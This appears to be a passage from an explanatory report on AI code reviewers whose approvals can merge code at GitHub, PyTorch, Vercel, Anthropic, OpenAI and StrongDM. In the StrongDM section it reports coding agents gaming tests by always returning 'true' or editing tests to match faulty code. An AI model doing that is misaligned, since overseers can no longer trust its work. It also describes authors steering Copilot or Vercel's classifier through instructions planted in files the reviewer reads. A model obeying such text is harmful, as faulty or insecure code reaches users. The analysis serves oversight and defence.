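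The fall in risk scores does not by itself show that changes became safer. Authors could clear the warning by getting the score below the threshold, so they had a reason to lower the score itself. Some will have made the change safer, for example by splitting off a dangerous part. But the model also reads the test plan, so an author might lower the score by describing the tests better without altering the code. Paraspatki and colleagues state that the score is a model's output and that none of their measures is a count of incidents.

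Engineers also complained that the system often picked the wrong reviewer. In a second experiment, on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5 per cent, Paraspatki and colleagues tested a method that gave more weight to a reviewer's recent and substantial work with the author and the files. The recommended reviewers commented 9.94 per cent more and accepted 7.77 per cent more changes, but the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold did not detectably differ.

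The first experiment was probably large enough to measure incidents directly. In the 2024 data, the riskiest 5 per cent of changes had about 80 incidents in about 9,050 changes. At that rate, each group in the experiment would have had about 70 incidents, enough to detect a drop by half. Paraspatki and colleagues leave the link to longer-term outcomes for future work.

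## GitHub, PyTorch and Vercel: AI reviewers whose approval counts

Meta built RADAR for its own code. Since September 2026, GitHub has let teams on Copilot's paid plans give an AI reviewer similar power by letting its approval satisfy the merge gate. PyTorch, an open-source library for building machine-learning models, has a system modelled on RADAR. Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a model to decide which changes to its largest codebase can skip human review.

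Most AI reviewers only comment on possible faults and leave the decision to somebody else. Suppose the invoice shop requires one approval for each change. If an AI reviewer only comments that the new date format looks fine, the pull request still waits for a colleague, who may find a fault the AI missed, but the author can merge at once, without anyone else having to look, if the AI's approval counts. Anthropic's first reviewer only commented. In November 2026 the company launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, fix and approve pull requests (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes*).

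### GitHub: Copilot's approving vote

In 2025, GitHub promised in *Code review in the age of AI* that developers would always make the final decision to merge. In July 2026, GitHub's documentation still described Copilot's reviews as comments that did not count towards required approvals. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators could allow Copilot's approvals to count. GitHub has arguably kept its promise, since a developer can still press the merge button, but that developer may no longer need a colleague's approval.

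The feature is in public preview and off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation in the enterprise. Organisation administrators can turn it on for all, some or none of their repositories, or let each repository's administrators choose. Repository administrators can also limit which file paths Copilot may approve. The invoice shop, for example, could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require a person to approve changes to tax calculations. If anyone adds commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, and the author can ask for a new review.

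Copilot's approval can now count towards a merge, but Copilot has no formal veto. GitHub's documentation describes a setting that lets it approve changes, but none that lets it block a merge by requesting changes. If Copilot finds a serious bug, it can comment and withhold its approval, but a human reviewer can still approve the change where one approval is enough.

Copilot's new vote could weaken GitHub's rule that a developer who asks Copilot's coding agent for a change can't supply the required approval. The documentation on approvals makes no exception for changes that Copilot wrote. If Copilot's approval counts for those too, a developer could request a change, get Copilot to approve it and merge it before any colleague had seen it. Copilot would then be reviewing code that Copilot wrote, with the risk of shared blind spots that Monperrus acknowledges.

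Teams can still insist on human approval for sensitive files by naming the team that must give it. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the examples of a data team that reviews every database script and a security team that must give two approvals for changes to login code. A general approval from Copilot should not satisfy such a rule.

Ten days after the first announcement, GitHub let Copilot handle more of the review. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot now marks its own comment as resolved once a later commit addresses it, and it writes the commit message when the author applies its suggested fix. Copilot can therefore find a fault, write the fix, resolve its own comment and approve the result, while the author only has to accept the fix. Some teams block merges while any comment is unresolved,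 so Copilot can now lift a block that its own comment created.

The same update lets Copilot build the software and run tests during a review, whereas before it relied on reading files. That should make its approvals better informed, as testing did for the engineers at Bashi.

### PyTorch: approvals for maintainers only

PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR in an AI coding playbook published in May. By November, the system was live as GreenLight and approving maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

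Under the plan, GreenLight may approve a change only if it rates the change low-risk and the author is a maintainer who already has the right to approve changes to the same files. The AI reviewer therefore replaces the second of two qualified people. A person must still approve outsiders' contributions, maintainers' changes to files outside their authority, and anything not rated low-risk.

PyTorch argues that this won't lower its standard for merging and will only remove delays for changes that are already easy to review. This is reasonable if second reviewers rarely found anything in such changes, but the playbook gives no figures on that and does not list the risk criteria. Meta trained its risk score on its internal records of serious incidents, and the playbook does not explain what an open-source version would use instead.

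With no second reviewer, PyTorch depends largely on the author to check the code. It expects maintainers who use an agent instead of writing code by hand to read every line and take responsibility for it. In May, the project did not accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main repository. If maintainers follow these rules, at least one expert has read every change that GreenLight approves. But an automated reviewer can't tell whether the maintainer has read the code, and a maintainer who knows that approval is likely may read less carefully.

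PyTorch planned two other safeguards. One is an AI tool that checks a list of points a person might forget, such as whether a change adds a new public function. PyTorch avoids calling this code review because it doesn't replace review by a person. The other is a waiting period for the owner of the affected code to examine a change before it merges. If the owner doesn't respond in time, the change can go ahead with an ordinary review.

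PyTorch requires a maintainer to approve outsiders' code before language models work on it. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that uses these models to help approved pull requests through to a merge. Running the models on a stranger's code can be dangerous because the tool pushes their output to PyTorch's test servers, which execute it. When a maintainer approves a pull request, the tool trusts the exact code and visible discussion at that moment, but not later additions.

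### Vercel: a classifier that decides who reviews

Vercel's largest codebase contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and it receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) explain in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* why the company stopped requiring a person to approve each one. Pull requests had taken an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Yet reviewers approved 52 per cent of them without a comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes.

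Phamous and colleagues distinguish two purposes of review: agreeing on what to build and checking that it works. They argue that most changes in a mature codebase need only the second, which AI can handle well. A classifier based on Google's Gemini model uses each change's code, title and description to give it one of two labels.

| Label | What it covers | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure | A person |
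| Low risk | Interface and styling, tests, documentation, reorganised code, and new features that are switched off | Vercel's agent |

Regardless of the classifier's label, a change to 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and files with designated code owners need a person's review. The classifier has to quote evidence from the code before it gives a label, so that the label doesn't depend only on a harmless-sounding title. Each assessment costs about five cents.

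Vercel states that high-risk changes always require human review, but that depends on the classifier recognising them. The classifier labels 93 per cent of data-integrity changes and 92 per cent of security changes as high-risk. The rest can merge without human review unless one of the fixed rules applies. Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards caution, but it labels a change low-risk by default when it finds no evidence of danger, which is the wrong default when it misses a danger.

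A low-risk label also doesn't mean the code is correct. Vercel's post describes no separate search for bugs before the agent approves a low-risk change. If the invoice shop used this system, the classifier might label the new date format an interface change and approve it, even if the code printed the wrong month. The shop would then depend on its automated tests to catch the error.

Vercel introduced the system in stages. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, and the team spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Engineers could then see the labels and dispute them, and after that stage the agent began approving low-risk changes. The company had decided in advance to stop if reverts or rollbacks rose above three times their usual rate, or if engineers turned against the system.

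| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Pull requests merged per active author each week | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Reviews per reviewer each week | 13 | Just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9 hours |
| High-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern | 6.3 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Rollbacks of the live site each week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

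The best argument for Vercel's arrangement is that reviewers handled risky changes faster and apparently more closely. They had fewer changes to read, and the label showed them which ones deserved attention. Other things may have changed at Vercel over the same weeks, but it is hard to see what else would have more than quadrupled the share of risky changes with a security concern.

The evidence on safety is encouraging but more limited. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed. With so few reverts, either group could have the higher underlying revert rate. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to send for review and may have picked the ones they were less sure of. Counting reverts also misses some faults, since an engineer may correct a mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Reviewers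 formally asked for changes on 0.9 per cent of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have asked for changes on about six of the 671.

The 58 per cent in the post's title is also hard to reconcile with these counts. People voluntarily reviewed 43 per cent of low-risk changes, so even if every change had been low-risk, at most 57 per cent could have skipped review. The title may describe a later period or include changes that the agent approved and a person also reviewed.

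One rollback during the trial involved an incident. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, but a person reviewed and approved it. Vercel reasonably takes this as evidence that the classifier worked, but it also shows that a human reviewer can miss a fault.

### Who sets the rule and who can influence the reviewer

| | Copilot | GreenLight | Vercel's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Administrators of the enterprise, organisation and repository | The PyTorch project | Vercel's engineers, with its head of compliance |
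| How an author could influence the result | By editing the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request | Through the code, though only trusted maintainers qualify | Through the code, the title, the description and the size of the change |
| What a wrong approval could cost | Depends on the repository | A fault in software that many other products use | A fault on a live website, which Vercel can roll back |

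Copilot gives the author the most direct influence over the review. A repository can contain files that tell Copilot what to look for, and according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads them from the branch under review rather than the main branch. This lets a team test new instructions before merging them, but an author, or the author's agent, could also add an instruction to ignore a certain kind of fault and then ask Copilot to approve the same pull request. Administrators can reduce this risk by leaving the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve.

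Vercel took more precautions because its classifier also reads text that the author controls. It removes invisible characters that could hide instructions to the model, and it never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. The model can't run code or use any tools, and if it gives an invalid answer, the change goes to a person. Vercel concludes that a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved. That understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk. Only the two fixed rules and the automated tests could then stop the change.

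An author could also get round Vercel's 100-file limit without attacking the model, by splitting a large change into several pull requests that each stay under it.

PyTorch avoids much of this problem by choosing whom to trust before any model reads the code, but it identifies authors by their accounts. If a maintainer's agent opened pull requests from the maintainer's own account, as the agents at Bashi did, the agent's code could get approvals meant for an expert's work. PyTorch also requires people to read every line, which prevents this only to the extent that maintainers follow the rule.

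PyTorch also has good reason to be stricter than Vercel. Vercel can restore the previous version of its own site, although that doesn't protect data a security fault has already exposed. A fault in a PyTorch release reaches other people's software, and PyTorch can't roll back their installations. PyTorch keeps its experiments with unreviewed AI code in separate repositories, partly because it can release fixes for those more quickly.

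### How accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer's recall is the share of real defects that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Published recall figures vary widely, even for the same tool. Greptile, the reviewer that Bob and Vycari use, reported recall of 82 per cent in its own test. It scored 45 per cent when another vendor, Augment Code, tested it on the same five repositories. DeepSource, which sells a competing product, collects both results in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. The test has only 50 cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Greptile and Augment Code probably differed in what they counted as finding a defect, or in how they set up the tool.

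More tests of this kind might not settle the matter. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, also from a vendor, notes that several of the published comparisons derive from the same set of 50 pull requests.

Martian, which does not sell a reviewer of its own in this comparison, used developers' behaviour in more than 300,000 real pull requests instead. CodeRabbit came first with an F1 score of 51.2 per cent, according to the Japanese version of *CodeRabbit tops independent AI code review benchmark* (Nakatsugawa, 2026), a post on CodeRabbit's own blog. F1 lies between precision and recall, so at least one of them was no higher than 51.2 per cent. By Martian's measure, the best tool in March 2026 missed about half of the problems, was wrong in about half of its comments, or both. Newer models have probably improved on that.

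Lin, Liang and colleagues studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments and found that developers rejected 56.3 per cent, mostly as false alarms, repetitions or outside the scope of the change. These figures come from Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026), an AI-generated article, so they need checking against the study. Busy developers may dismiss valid warnings, so a rejected comment isn't always wrong.

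GitHub reports that when it replaced Copilot's single reviewing agent with several that combine their findings, developers addressed 47 per cent more high-severity comments per review, 31 per cent more medium-severity ones and 11 per cent more low-severity ones. The announcement gives no starting figures, and the increases don't measure how many defects Copilot still misses. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents an open benchmark for AI reviewers that GitHub released in October. The benchmark uses representative pull requests and several sources of evidence about what a reviewer should find, so it may allow fairer comparisons than the vendors' own tests.

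### Why accurate comments don't guarantee accurate approvals

All these figures measure comments. Pipeline Mag notes that, by mid-September, GitHub had published no data on how often Copilot's approvals were correct. The accuracy of comments is a poor substitute because errors have different consequences in comments and approvals. A false alarm in a comment wastes a developer's time and may lead the team to ignore the tool. If a false alarm leads an AI reviewer to withhold approval, a person reviews a good change unnecessarily, which often does little harm, but a missed fault is much more serious once the approval counts.

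A high share of correct approvals can be misleading, so the share of faulty changes that an AI reviewer approves is a more useful measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer catches half of them but wrongly holds back 100 of the 980 good changes. It approves 890 changes, of which 880 are good, so 98.9 per cent of its approvals are correct. A reviewer that approved everything would be right almost as often, 98 per cent of the time, but it would approve all 20 faulty changes instead of 10.

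The closest evidence on approvals is what happened to the changes afterwards, such as how many Vercel reverted. Other companies have built similar systems. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Customer.io, which makes marketing software, says it wanted AI to handle routine changes such as documentation fixes and minor updates, so that reviewers could concentrate on work that needs human judgement.

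Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that AI alone approved 19.2 per cent of all its pull requests. Any engineer can ask for a human review, and whoever ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it. That gives engineers a strong reason to check their own code, so a clean record reflects their care as well as the AI's judgement. A company could measure the AI's judgement separately by giving it a mix of sound changes and changes with known serious faults, then counting how many of the faulty ones it approves.

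## Anthropic: review when tens of thousands of changes merge each day

On its busiest day in September 2026, Anthropic merged more changes than Vercel's largest codebase receives in a year. Anthropic sells both the agent that writes much of this code and the AI tool that reviews it, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that the arrangement works.

### From 2,500 merges a day to 30,000

In October, Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merges a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September into its monorepo, a single code repository that most of the company shares. The September figure appears to be a peak rather than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows merges running at about 17,000 a day in early September and reaching 30,401 on the 9th.

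Git, the standard source-control software, could not cope with this growth. Seven people replaced it in five months and also built a new review tool, Antique. Newman (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Scion* that a similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, although Google's was harder. The best argument for letting agents produce code so quickly is that a small team finished in months what would once have taken years.

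Anthropic calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite" and says it produces more code whenever it removes a bottleneck. If so, faster review won't give reviewers spare time, because more changes will arrive. Grazier made the opposite choice at Whelk, where one person's reading speed limits how fast the software can grow.

### The arithmetic of reading

At five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, or the whole working day of more than 300 people.

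| Changes read each day | Minutes per change | Hours of reading | People reading for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (the May average) | 5 | 208 | 26 |
| 17,000 (early September) | 5 | 1,417 | 177 |
| 30,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 313 |
| 30,000 | 15 | 7,500 | 938 |
| 3,000 (the riskiest tenth of 30,000) | 15 | 750 | 94 |

Sadowski and colleagues found that engineers at Google spent 3.2 hours a week reviewing code. At that rate, reviewing the 30,000 daily changes would take about 3,900 engineers, even at five minutes per change.

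The last row is more realistic. If a risk score worked as well on agents' code as Meta's did in its 2024 test, 94 full-time readers could spend 15 minutes on each of the changes behind about two-fifths of serious incidents. That is still a large team, but a company with too few people to read every change could still have people read many of them.

### Code Review: several agents comment on each change

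Anthropic's main response was Code Review, which it runs on nearly every pull request and has sold since March. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The pull request's author receives one summary, along with comments on particular lines. Larger changes get more agents, and the average review takes about 20 minutes.

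| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive comments, before Code Review | 16 per cent |
| Pull requests with substantive comments, with Code Review | 54 per cent |
| Changes over 1,000 lines with at least one finding | 84 per cent, with an average of 7.5 findings |
| Changes under 50 lines with at least one finding | 31 per cent, with an average of 0.5 findings |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1 per cent |

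In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem on their own.

The figure of under 1 per cent probably understates the false alarms, because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it as incorrect. The rise from 16 to 54 per cent shows that authors received more comments, but it does not measure how many faults remained.

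The averages also imply that small changes had more findings per line. Changes of fewer than 50 lines averaged half a finding, or more than 10 per thousand lines, while changes of over 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, or fewer than 7.5 per thousand. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the agents may miss more in them, as people do. All these figures date from March, when fewer than 3,000 changes merged into the monorepo each day.

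Code Review typically costs customers $15 to $25 per review. Five minutes of a person's time would be cheaper unless that person cost more than $180 an hour, but the review would be much shallower. Code Review can also read hundreds of changes at once, which helps teams with a long queue.

### How a change gets into Claude Code

The fullest description of Anthropic's process concerns Claude Code, which has its own repository outside the monorepo. Claude writes about 90 per cent of its code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with two colleagues, describes these steps before a merge:

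1. Claude runs the tests and builds the software. Another agent then reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. Once the pull request is open, the required checks run. Code Review looks for bugs, and a separate review looks for security faults.
3. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody.
4. A merge queue applies the change to the latest main branch and runs the checks again.

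An unresolved finding from either AI review blocks the merge, so the agents have a veto. In the customer version, which Anthropic's *Code Review* documents, findings neither approve nor block a change by default.

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March, it said that approval was "still a human call". By July, Cat Wu was telling Willison that Code Review fully reviewed changes to the "outer layers" of the product. The Claude Code team no longer requires a person's approval for changes in the lowest risk tier, but it never counts an agent's approval as a person's, whereas GitHub let Copilot's approval count. The result is much the same, except that the Claude Code team's record doesn't show an agent's approval as a person's.

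The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the pull request's author, who may not have written any of the code, so a change can merge without any colleague seeing the code. A two-person rule like Bashi's would forbid this.

### What people still review

Anthropic's advice to customers is similar to its own practice. In its training material, Anthropic recommends that agents make the same review passes on every pull request, while people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. It also tells customers to require a code owner's approval.

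People at Anthropic still review several kinds of change themselves:

- **Billing, the automatic updater and the configuration of the tests.** These always need a person, according to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's critique of the process.
- **The core of Claude Code.** A code owner reviews every change to it. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, also has an owner who must approve any edit.
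- **Security-sensitive code and legal risk.** In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wants security experts to review the code and a lawyer to judge the legal risk.
- **Product design.** Fung also wants product managers and designers to judge whether a feature is any good.

If the invoice shop followed these rules, a person would probably have to approve its new date format, because the change affects billing. It makes sense to keep people in charge of the test configuration for the same reason as with Bob.

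Agents have also taken over some of the direction right. A team can tell Claude Tag, an agent in the chat program Slack, to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request for each and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. People choose the channel and the standing instruction, and the agent finds the tasks. In July, Wu said Claude Tag landed 65 per cent of the product engineering team's pull requests.

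### Checks after the merge

In Claude Code's repository, merged code reaches customers in stages. The team first places the change behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature on for some users and off for others. Anthropic's employees try the change, then it goes to customers who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable one. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag or undo the change.

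These stages give people another chance to stop a change now that they no longer read most of the code. Wu's team releases a feature only if enough employees keep using it, so employees also influence which features customers get. But employees aren't typical users, and they may never try, for example, the invoice settings that a small German shop uses.

Automated testing has a capacity problem too. The number of test jobs at Anthropic grew 25-fold in six months, according to the company's *Agentic coding is straining CI*. Anthropic uses a service that selects the tests a change could affect, and patched it three times before finding a lasting solution. Running only the selected tests saves a lot of computing, but if the service wrongly skips one, a fault can pass the required checks and be discovered only after the merge.

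### When agents review one another

Agents also respond to the reviews. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, says that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly fixes failed checks, addresses reviewers' comments and resolves conflicts with other changes. The pull request's author may return to find it already corrected.

Review can also go on too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code the change had not introduced. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The limit is useful because each repair can introduce a new fault, and a reviewer that searches long enough will nearly always find something to criticise.

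While building the new source-control system, Anthropic extensively used adversarial review, in which one agent looks for flaws in another's work. Willison quotes the company as saying this was very effective but could be "myopic", so skilled engineers also had to steer Claude away from over-engineering the system to meet hypothetical concerns. A reviewing agent can judge whether a failure is possible, but somebody also has to decide whether it is likely enough to justify more code.

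The main criticism in paddo's post is that every reviewer in Anthropic's published process is Claude. The copies that vote on a finding may therefore share the blind spots that Monperrus wanted different models to cover. Between 20 September and 27 October, paddo's own system used other companies' models for 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of those reviews, the other model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files.

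The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, so the sample is smaller than the number of reviews suggests. Some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Paddo also did not report what happened when Claude reviewed the same changes again, so some of the benefit may come from a second review rather than a different model. A separate test by paddo supports the idea of shared blind spots more directly. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini passed them every time.

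About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, so adding those models as reviewers would make some extra work for Anthropic. But the company could test the criticism with little effort by having another model review a random sample of merged changes. If it did not want to send its code to a competitor, it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

The Claude Code team tests its reviewer against known failures. When a merged change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of test cases, and it rejects any update to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score on that set. This should stop the reviewer from missing the same fault twice, but it provides less evidence about whether the reviewer will catch faults that neither people nor Claude has found yet.

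### Defects that reached users

Claude Code's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. That is encouraging, but the number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, there would have been a fifth more reverts.

Anthropic also released several new models over those months, so the fall may be due to better code as well as better review. The revert count, like Vercel's, leaves out faults that engineers fix in other ways, which at Anthropic include turning off a flag.

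None of these figures measures how many defects reached users or how much harm they did. Incidents can increase even when each change is less likely to cause one. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring live systems, had 32 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 18.5 a quarter in 2024, while its pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. Incidents per change therefore fell by about 30 per cent, but their total rose by 73 per cent. If merges grow twelvefold, as Anthropic's did between May and the September peak, the rate of faulty changes has to fall by about 92 per cent to keep their number level. Many of Anthropic's merges may be internal or research code that no customer uses, which is another reason to count customers' problems directly.

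The figures also don't measure how well people understand the code. The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. That was already true of most large codebases, but reviewers used to learn the parts they read. In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic (2025), more than half of 132 engineers and researchers said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Fung now advises engineers with a question about the code to ask Claude before looking for the author. If Claude has misunderstood the code, its explanation may repeat the mistake its review missed.

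## OpenAI and StrongDM: agents merge and people set the direction

The Claude Code team still requires a person's approval for its riskier changes. A team at OpenAI and another at StrongDM, which makes security software, have given up routine human code review. People on both teams decide what to build and what counts as working, and leave the code to agents.

### OpenAI: a million lines and no required reviewer

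In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started a product in an empty repository, with a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months, Codex had produced about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. The team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The number of engineers directing the agents had grown from three to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

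The average pull request therefore added about 670 lines. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to review one colleague's work. By comparison, the median change in Google's logs touched 24 lines.

A change usually goes through these steps:

1. An engineer describes the task in a prompt.
2. Codex makes the change, runs the application to check its behaviour, and reviews its own work.
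3. Codex opens a pull request, and other agents review it.
4. The authoring agent answers their comments and revises the code until the reviewing agents are satisfied.
5. The agent often merges the pull request itself.

People may review a pull request but don't have to. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that for this team "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but concedes that the approach would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code.

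In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that the authoring agent let reviewing agents "bully" it into so many revisions that some changes never settled. The team then told reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor problems, and allowed the author to postpone or reject comments. That stopped the endless revisions but left the reviewers with a weak veto, since the authoring agent can overrule them.

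The author needs some freedom to refuse a reviewer's suggestions, because a reviewer can break correct code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) separately counts the programs a reviewing model breaks and those it repairs. Lopopolo gives neither these counts for OpenAI's reviewers nor the rate of defects that reached users.

### The rules and plans behind the code

The team mainly maintains the environment Codex works in, which Lopopolo calls the harness. A file of about 100 lines directs each agent to fuller documents on the product, its design and its known weaknesses. For complex work, the repository also holds an execution plan with a log of progress and decisions, so an agent in a later session can continue without asking anyone.

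Automated checks enforce a strict structure: each part of the product has the same layers, and code in one layer may depend on others only in a fixed order. If an agent breaks the rule, the error message explains how to comply. Codex wrote these checks too, but the engineers decided what they should enforce. For example, when an alert revealed a missing time limit on a network call, Lopopolo asked Codex to fix it and to add a rule requiring a limit on every such call.

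Codex also copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They wrote down "golden principles", and background agents now look for code that departs from them and open pull requests to correct it. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, after which they merge automatically. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), people give the proposals a thumbs up or down, and the agents use those answers in the next round.

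People also set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions a feature must meet) and judge the outcome. Agents refer a problem to them when it requires human judgement. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he still spends much of his time on entirely new products and the hardest reorganisations of existing code, where the models need more guidance.

A person also decides when to prepare a release, and must approve a smoke test (a quick trial of the main functions) before the application goes to users. The team therefore still has a veto over releases, though it gave up its veto over merges. This is the best defence of its arrangement, because a bad merge doesn't reach users at once. But a smoke test is a coarse check. It would show that the shop's invoice page had stopped opening, but probably not that German customers were getting English month names.

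Most human code review now happens after the merge, and only on a sample. Lopopolo compares this to leading 500 engineers and reading some of their code to learn where they are struggling. Like Meta's deferred review, reviewing after the merge can improve later changes but can't block the one being reviewed.

By January 2026, each engineer was merging five to ten pull requests per day, and switching between so many agents exhausted them. They built Symphony, which assigns an agent to each open ticket in a task tracker. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how Symphony grew out of the same project. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports OpenAI's figure that some teams merged six times as many pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony. Tessl reports that pull requests per engineer rose from 3.5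 to 70 per week across several models, but Lopopolo's own post gives 3.5 per day, which would make the increase about fourfold, not twentyfold.

Symphony makes it easy for people to veto an agent's work. When an agent sends an engineer a pull request, the engineer either accepts it or marks it for rework, in which case Symphony discards the code and starts again. The engineer is supposed to work out first what the agent lacked. Agents can also file new tickets, which gives them some say in the direction of the work.

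### StrongDM: hidden scenarios and simulated services

StrongDM's AI team started in July 2025 with three people. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. The team uses the term "software factory" for the system that does this work instead.

The agents soon found a way around ordinary tests. If a test only checks that a function returns "true", an agent can write a function that always returns "true". An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code. McCarthy's team responded with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them.

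A language model judges whether each trial run of a scenario would probably have satisfied the user. The team calls the resulting score satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

Suppose the invoice shop simulates 1,000 purchases and the model approves 970 of the invoices. Satisfaction is 97 per cent, but the other 30 invoices might be those of every German customer in the test. An average is a better measure of minor annoyances than of rare, serious failures, which are what StrongDM's product needs protection against. Willison (2026) notes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the product manages users' permissions, and that security software is "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

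To run enough scenarios, the team built "digital twins", which are imitations of the services its product connects to, including Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack and Google Docs. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, says agents built them largely from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, aimed for them to work with the services' popular client libraries just as the real services did. Simulated users could then run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the services' usage limits or endangering real accounts.

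The client libraries help because StrongDM's agents didn't write them. If an agent misread Okta's documentation in the same way for the product and the twin, the two might work together but fail with the real Okta. A library that real customers use could expose the error. The twin can still miss undocumented behaviour or fall behind when the service changes. In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), team member Navan Chauhan lists this drift as a failure mode, along with checks that test the wrong thing and agents that learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user.

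Repeated testing also reveals information about the hidden scenarios. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, results go back to the agents, and the loop continues until the scenarios pass and keep passing. If the agents learn enough about each failure, they can gradually fit the code to the scenarios without reading them. StrongDM could check for this by reserving some scenarios for a final test and never giving the agents the results.

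Even a hidden scenario tests only what somebody thought to include. If nobody at the shop writes one for German invoices, invoices with English month names will pass every time. A human reviewer may miss the mistake too, but a German-speaking colleague can notice it without having thought to look for it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also warns that replacing a fixed set of tests with a measure such as satisfaction requires care.

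McCarthy doesn't report a defect count, so outsiders can't tell how well the scenarios replace review. The factory is also expensive. McCarthy suggests a team has room to improve if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which Willison converts to about $20,000 a month.

### Who writes the plan and who accepts it

Giving people the direction right means little if agents write the specification and nobody checks it. The two teams handle this differently.

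| Decision | OpenAI's team | StrongDM's AI team |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | People set priorities; agents can also file tickets | People define the purpose, the scenarios and the limits |
| Detailed specification | Can come after the code: agents draft it from a version the team has refined | People complete it before agents start work alone |
| Plan for a change | The repository stores it; no routine human approval | No human approval once the specification is complete |
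| Whether the result is acceptable | Tests and reviewing agents, then a person before release | A language model judges the scenarios |

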